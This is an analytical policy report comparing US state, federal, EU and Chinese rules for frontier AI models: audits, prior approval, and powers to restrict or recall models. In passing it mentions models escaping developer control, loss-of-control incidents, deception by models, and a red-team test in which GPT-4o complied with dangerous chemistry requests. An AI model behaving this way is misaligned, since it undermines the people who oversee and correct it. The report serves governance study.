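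California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. New York left out these protections. Outsiders will rarely notice when a company skips a test it promised to run, so a state without such protections may never learn of the breach.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Ziosi counts among the laws that SB 53 inspired. AEI describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

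### New York's lost release ban

The RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Under that rule, a developer's own test results could have become evidence that a release was illegal.

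Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version repealed the whole original article and replaced it with one that does not contain the ban. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The final act also omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

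The one remaining condition on release is administrative and unrelated to safety. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement that names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and has paid its share of the office's costs. Morrison Foerster put the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day.

### California's outside assessors

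Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026, California passed two laws about potential auditors.

SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming one by 1 January 2028, including technical skill and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. Each IVO will report annually on its methods, funding and changes to its governance, but the law does not require it to report its findings on particular models.

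The scheme is voluntary. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to release a model. So far the state has agreed to assess only the IVOs, though Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said its signing showed that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks" (Office of Sen. McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

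A developer also gains little in law by volunteering. As first proposed, SB 813 gave civil immunity for harm caused by any model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law has no such safe harbour. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit's compliance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit as evidence of care, but the injured person can still win. Failure to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability either.

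AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must turn down work where a financial or personal interest would compromise them, and they may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, but the final version does not. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Under AB 1405, developers still decide whether to have an audit, unless another law requires one.

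### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and it was still not law in November. It classifies developers by spending as well as revenue, measured over three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could fall under the federal bill without being subject to the extra duties in California and New York.

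Section 4 would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor would get access to records, staff and systems, and would report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, and where and why it departed from it. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

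Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also requires very large developers to retain an IVO, licensed by the federal government, to assess whether their precautions are good enough. The assessments take place at least every six months and cover internal use as well as released models. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. Within 14 days the developer must describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response, which the developer must pass on to the government within 30 days of receiving the original report.

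The standard for all this is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The bill gives no formula, but one natural reading is to compare expected values. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If weaker safeguards raised the chance to 1 in 20, the expected loss would be $50 billion and the model would fail.

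On this reading, a more useful model may carry more risk. The assessor would also have to estimate a probability that no capability test measures directly. A test can show that a model helps a novice with a weapon, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what else stops them. Because each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, two competent IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model.

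If an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order to restrict or suspend the model. The 72-hour deadline starts when the IVO makes its determination, so it does not limit how long the IVO takes to reach one.

Short of such an emergency, the bill is less clear about what follows a poor assessment. A very large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, misses a reporting deadline or misleads the government. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The fines do not plainly cover leaving a serious weakness unfixed, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The bill is clearer about the IVO, which loses its licence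 if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

The bill would also displace much of the state legislation. One clause would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. Developers would have a single set of rules. Incident reporting would become stricter in one respect, because loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

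### Keeping a promise and making a good one

A compliance audit and an adequacy audit can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In the chemistry exercise by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests. Suppose its developer's framework had required stronger safeguards for any model that complied with more than 20%, and the developer released the model without them. A compliance auditor would report a breach. If the framework had set the threshold at 60%, the same release would pass the compliance audit, and only someone judging adequacy could object that 60% is far too high.

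A compliance audit is easier to do well than an adequacy assessment because it resembles ordinary auditing, and the developer cannot complain that the auditor has invented a new standard. But it can only be as demanding as the framework it starts from. An adequacy assessment can catch a bad framework, though it also lets a private assessor overrule the developer on questions that experts still dispute.

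SB 813 nearly drew the same distinction. A California State Assembly analysis describes a 2026 version of the bill in which a new state commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and separate, more advanced standards for safety. The final law has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards.

### Do penalties reward vague promises?

Critics worry that this approach punishes precision. A developer that promises to test its models every three months breaks the law if it tests late, while one that promises to test them "regularly" almost never does. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the company to promise less, and the frameworks could end up weaker than when they were voluntary.

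There is a little evidence of this. Anthropic's promises have become less specific, but it began loosening them before anyone had proposed SB 53, and it gave plausible scientific reasons. The separate compliance documents that Anthropic and OpenAI keep could be a way to prevent prosecutors from enforcing their firmer promises, or a convenience for companies that answer to more than one government.

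A developer can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change to their framework, along with a justification. The law would have allowed Anthropic's last-minute change to its security standard in May 2025, and the company could have released Claude Opus 4 before publishing the change.

The laws do offer some protection, because they ban misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A developer may leave a firm promise out of its California framework, but if it tells customers it keeps that promise, the claim must be true. Developers must also publish summaries of their evaluation results, however loosely they word their rules, so readers can see when a company released a model despite worrying findings.

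Supporters also reply that the law can set a minimum for what a framework must contain. SB 53 requires ten topics, and a framework that skipped one would not comply. New York requires a little more detail. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest. It would require the Commerce Department to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, covering each topic in section 4, and to review them every year. Such rules could require a developer to name its tests, give dates for them and state what result would trigger which safeguard, and an auditor could then check each item.

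Minimum content rules would address most of the complaint about vagueness. They would do less to prevent low standards, because a developer can describe in detail a threshold that no model will reach for years. Section 4 refers to thresholds that the developer uses, and leaves regulators to decide how far "minimum requirements" can dictate them. The bill's other safeguard against a weak framework, the IVO's judgement of adequacy, would apply only to very large developers. To cover the rest, regulators would have to set the thresholds themselves, which would create the legal pass mark that "trust but verify" was meant to avoid.

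## Require approval before release

Supporters of prior approval want the law to bar frontier developers from releasing a model until a public authority has reviewed the evidence and agreed that the model meets the required standard.

Supporters of requiring approval before release worry most about harms that nobody can undo. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off when something goes wrong. It loses that option once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because other people may have copied them. Even a quick shutdown comes too late if someone has already used the model to make and release a pathogen.

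Suppose that a month's review of each new model costs the public $500 million in delayed benefits, and that a dangerous model could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The reviews pay for themselves if they prevent one such catastrophe per 2,000 models. These figures are invented, and reviewers would have to catch the dangerous model, but the example shows how someone can favour a gate while believing that nearly every model is safe.

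Requiring prior approval also makes unclear evidence count against the developer. If Anthropic had needed to prove that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research to get approval, the company's own doubts could have kept the model off the market. Supporters think developers should carry the burden of proof because they have the model, the records and the money for more tests. Anthropic would put the burden on the government. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, from October 2026, describes a draft under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, and only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

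A rule that binds every developer also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because it feared falling behind careless rivals, and a compulsory review would delay those rivals too. The argument is weaker for foreign companies, because an American law can keep their models off the American market but can't make them slow down at home.

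### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make federal testing a condition of release. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold that California uses. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and give the Secretary of Energy whatever the programme needs, which could include the code, training data, weights and details of the training.

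Nobody could sell, release or open-source such a system in the United States without meeting these duties. A developer that broke this rule would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

The programme would run classified tests to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers deception by the model, weaponisation by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. It also covers loss of control, which the bill defines so broadly that a chatbot ignoring a request for a short answer might count. Testers would have to attack the safeguards at least as hard as they expect real attackers to. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

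The bill attaches no consequence to a bad report. It sets no pass mark and gives the Secretary no power to refuse a release, so the developer decides whether to release, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory but defer the question of whether to require approval before release. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and certification. The department would also draw up options, possibly including nationalisation, for responding if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

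Supporters see even this as progress. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute that campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence, welcomes the disclosure of essentially all information about a system before release and the precedent of imposing costs, "even small ones", on AI development. But it points out that developers would not have to disclose anything before they start training a model or use it internally.

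The text defines "developer" to include anyone who takes steps to start a large training run, so the Secretary could perhaps request information at that stage. But the ban applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, notes that the bill provides no new funding and does not let the Energy Department regulate developers. The post still calls the compulsory disclosure a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to become active regulation. MIRI hopes for a similar outcome.

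Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's breaches. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the urgency of new rules.

Other senators were discussing a different way to shift the burden of proof. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might gain the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a release.

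Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what any AI legislation would look like. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the senators will have to reintroduce theirs.

### California's SB 1047

California came close to a binding release rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm.

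SB 1047 would have let developers decide whether to release a model without an agency's approval. The Attorney General could have sued if the developer broke the law and caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A bad test result would have mattered in such a suit, because a developer that released the model anyway would have had to explain why the risk was reasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no release ban.

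### What China tests for

Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

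A technical standard published in 2024 sets out how companies carry out the assessment. They sample their training data for illegal content, put a bank of questions to the model and score its answers against minimum pass rates. The questions test both whether the model refuses when it should and whether it refuses too often, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject.

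Most of these tests concern speech. The standard's first category is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or threaten national unity. Other categories cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of privacy and other personal rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. The standard's question bank does not test whether a model can help a novice make a chemical weapon or break into a well-defended network.

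Hundreds of Chinese services have completed the process, so a government can make developers pass a test before release without halting the industry. But the system was designed mainly to control content, so it provides little evidence about whether a gate can stop the release of models with catastrophic capabilities. It also shows how a government can use approval power for its own political ends.

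### The American voluntary window

The White House considered a compulsory review in 2026 and rejected it. According to The Next Web, a draft executive order would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump scrapped a planned signing on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The order he signed on 2 June, EO 14409, made the review voluntary and, as Tom's Hardware reported, cut it to 30 days.

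The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers may ask whether a model they are building meets a classified cyber threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they may also help choose the "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, that will receive it after the government. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

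The 30-day review window is a maximum, not a waiting period, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government has no veto, and a developer can release a model even if the evaluators haven't finished.

The order left the details to a framework due by 1 August. Officials met the deadline, but little is known about the framework. An official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed on 3 August that it was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report drawing on Axios, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The White House planned to share the criteria for covered models only with developers and researchers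 who needed them.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say when companies would start using the framework. On 10 September, CBS News found that the White House had still not published it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a covered model's developer has agreed to, or whether any model has gone through the process.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a partial remedy in October. Federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, would assess models independently, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

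Some lawyers doubt that the arrangement will stay voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Before the framework was finished, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions.

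The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern: major developers might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a much stronger measure than anything in the order.

The administration has continued to rely on voluntary commitments. On 3 December it met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

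### Proof and deadlines for drugs and aircraft

Advocates of prior approval often point to medicines and aircraft, where the burden of proof is on the applicant. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence", normally from controlled trials, that it works. An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets published airworthiness standards and has no unsafe features.

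In both cases, the applicant must prove something specific. The drug company names a disease and a group of patients. The aircraft manufacturer generally has to show that the structure can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use, and nobody has agreed on a comparable margin for its safeguards. If an authority demanded proof that a model is safe without saying what counts as proof, developers would have to guess and officials would have very wide discretion.

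The law also has to specify what happens when an agency misses its deadline. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a novel drug within about ten months of accepting it for review. If the FDA is late, the company still can't sell the drug. Aircraft manufacturers likewise have to wait for a certificate. An application for a large airliner normally expires after five years, and a manufacturer that needs longer may have to meet newer standards.

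Clinical trials, by contrast, can begin without explicit approval. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its plans, unless the agency orders a hold.

An AI law could treat an evaluator's silence as refusal, but then an understaffed evaluator could stop releases by falling behind. It could instead treat silence as approval, which could let a dangerous model through because the queue was too long. EO 14409 resembles the rule for trials, except that the government cannot order a hold. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up the programme but sets no deadline for testing a particular model, and it leaves open whether a developer that has handed everything over must wait for the report.

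### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

An approval gate can fail even when the applicant carries the burden of proof and the authority has decades of experience. The FAA has long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers, so some Boeing employees checked their own employer's designs on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In 2020, a House committee blamed Boeing for withholding crucial information and the FAA for inadequate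 oversight, and found conflicts of interest in the delegation system.

The FAA depended on Boeing to supply the evidence and to do much of the checking of it. An AI authority could easily become as dependent on developers, since they employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would offer some protection by letting the government demand a model's weights and run its own tests.

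Requiring approval before release offers less protection against late changes like the one to MCAS. Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards, sometimes after release, so test results for one version may be a poor guide to the next. The bill applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but it doesn't define a substantial change or specify when a developer must have a model retested.

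## Allow release, with a power to restrict or withdraw

A law can also let developers release models without permission and give a public authority the power to restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The authority then has to justify each intervention, whereas under prior approval the developer has to justify each release.

American law treats cars roughly this way. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

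The main argument for doing the same with AI is that harmless models aren't held up because of dangerous ones. Suppose one new frontier model in 50 is dangerous enough to stop. An approval rule delays all 50, while a stopping power interrupts only one, if the authority spots it. A stopping power also makes uncertain test results easier to handle. Officials who run an approval gate must say yes or no on the evidence they have, whereas officials with a stopping power can ask questions, run their own tests, or order the developer to switch off one function and leave the rest on the market. Evidence often improves after release, because users find weaknesses that no laboratory looked for.

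Supporters also think audits need to be backed by this power. The advocacy group ARI notes that a private market for independent assurance of frontier models does not yet exist. It wants the government to do this work first and gradually hand it over to the private market, while always keeping the authority to act.

The weakness of this approach is that the authority may act too late. If it is understaffed, it may allow the release of a dangerous model, and a recall cannot retrieve published weights. Several of the proposals therefore apply to models before companies release them.

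### From evaluation to recall under the EU's AI Act

The EU already has such a law. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Article 55 requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack it as a hostile user might. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider breaks the law if it skips the tests, even if the model is harmless, or if it finds a serious risk and does nothing about it.

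Article 92 lets the Commission run its own evaluation if the provider's documents don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request three kinds of measure:

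- The provider must take steps to comply with its basic duties.
- It must reduce a risk, if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
- It must restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The article requires no separate finding for the last of these. The Commission must show only that the measure is "necessary and appropriate", although EU law also requires its measures to be proportionate. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

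Article 93 only lets the Commission make requests, but Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one. It can also fine a provider for breaching its duties under the Act, giving false information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

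The Act has no equivalent of the 50-casualty threshold in the American proposals, and it sets no expiry date for restrictions. This gives the Commission wide discretion, but so far it has confirmed only that it has sent requests for information, its mildest power.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Article 55 does not define an adequate evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its safety and security chapter sets out a sequence of steps for companies.

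The company first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It analyses each risk, partly through evaluations, and compares the result with acceptance criteria it wrote in advance. For these four risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, and the company must allow a safety margin for error.

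A company that signs the chapter promises to go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it judges them unacceptable, or expects that they soon will be, it must act before it proceeds. It can add safeguards, or hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and must then reassess the risks.

A signatory whose criteria allowed a model to comply with at most 20% of the dangerous requests in the chemistry exercise could not release one that complied with half. It would have to improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The signatory still chooses the 20% limit, as it would under its own safety framework. But it must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, so an outside authority can see and challenge the criteria.

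Signing the Code is voluntary and changes how a provider can prove that it meets its duties under the Act, but not the duties themselves. Article 55 lets a provider rely on the Code until the EU publishes formal technical standards, while a provider that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that other providers can expect more requests for information. It also considers commitments under the Code when it sets fines.

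Signing the Code does not give a company immunity, however, and only the formal standards will create a legal presumption that a company complies. Breaking a promise under the Code is also not an offence in itself, unlike a company's breach of its own framework in California. If a signatory released a model that it had judged unacceptable, the Commission would have to argue that the company had failed in its duty under Article 55 to reduce the risk, and the company's own assessment would be strong evidence.

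OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign at all.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

No American statute gives an authority a comparable power over frontier models in general. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in its July 2026 text, would create one by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favours the bill, calls this emergency authority a unique provision.

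The Secretary could order a developer not to train the model further, release it or use it internally. The ban could be total or limited to certain users, purposes or means of access. The order could also let the model run if specified safeguards were in place. Unless it said otherwise, the order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by renaming a slightly altered copy.

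The bill provides for two successive orders. The first is provisional and needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but may skip these steps if the danger is too imminent to wait and the Secretary explains why in writing. In that case, the developer gets its chance to fix the problem after the order takes effect.

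A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and hand over the information behind it. If the developer waits until day 10, the decision can come as late as day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The Secretary cannot issue the same provisional order again without materially different facts.

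A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging this kind of risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them, which could draw on evaluation results. Outside assessors must make referrals, and the government can also get new evidence by ordering a very large developer to undergo an extra outside assessment at any time.

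The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for ending it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed. If a developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

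Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so in practice the government could halt a model for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order. Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

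Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the court to block any other attempt.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revised version would let states keep stronger laws, which the July text would have displaced. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

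### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would need an order from a federal judge before it could halt a model. Only the Commerce Department could ask for one, and no other federal agency could suspend a model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The damage thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

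This protects developers against a hasty or vindictive official. But the model stays in use while the two sides argue, unless the judge acts at once. A FRONTIER order, by contrast, takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The judge would also have to weigh technical evidence that specialists disagree about.

After Politico published the draft on 16 October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it would take existing powers away from other agencies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, agreed that the draft was weaker but still called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was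 more than other frontier laboratories had done.

Anthropic quickly said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 30 November, Amodei published an outline of possible legislation that included independent safety testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe. Critics responded that even this would not stop the most dangerous advances (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

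### The SAFE AI Act and California's plan

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Act would let states adopt stricter rules.

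By 4 December the outline had become a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider it the strongest of the federal proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This partly resembles prior approval, but Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act goes further and would require a licence for each advanced model. The SAFE draft's emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

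California's plan, released on 18 November and described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), includes baseline state standards, outside testing from training through deployment, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also have to prepare verified ways of shutting down their own models.

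UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that officials could issue an emergency order only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it when the imminent danger has passed. Afterwards, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its guidance.

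The state would intervene only as a last resort. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that it would also apply when a developer tries to contain one and fails.

California's recommendations have no legal force yet. Governor Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly in January if they don't finish in time, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

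The federal proposals will be harder to enact. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to pass a bill in the House, but not to reach the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

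The table compares these powers and also covers the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill with a lower threshold. A dash means that public summaries of the proposal do not settle the point.

| Measure | Who may act | On what finding | Who bears the burden | For how long | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Mitigation: serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Restriction or recall: necessary and appropriate | Commission, though the provider must show that it complies with the Act | No fixed limit | Disputed |
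| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Covered |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department | — | Covers "release or use" |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary | Emergency order: serious and immediate danger | — | — | Tests come before internal use |
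| California's plan | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | State | Until the imminent danger passes | Standards apply from training onward; reach of shutdown power unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident has occurred | — | — | Not covered |

### Is the bar too high?

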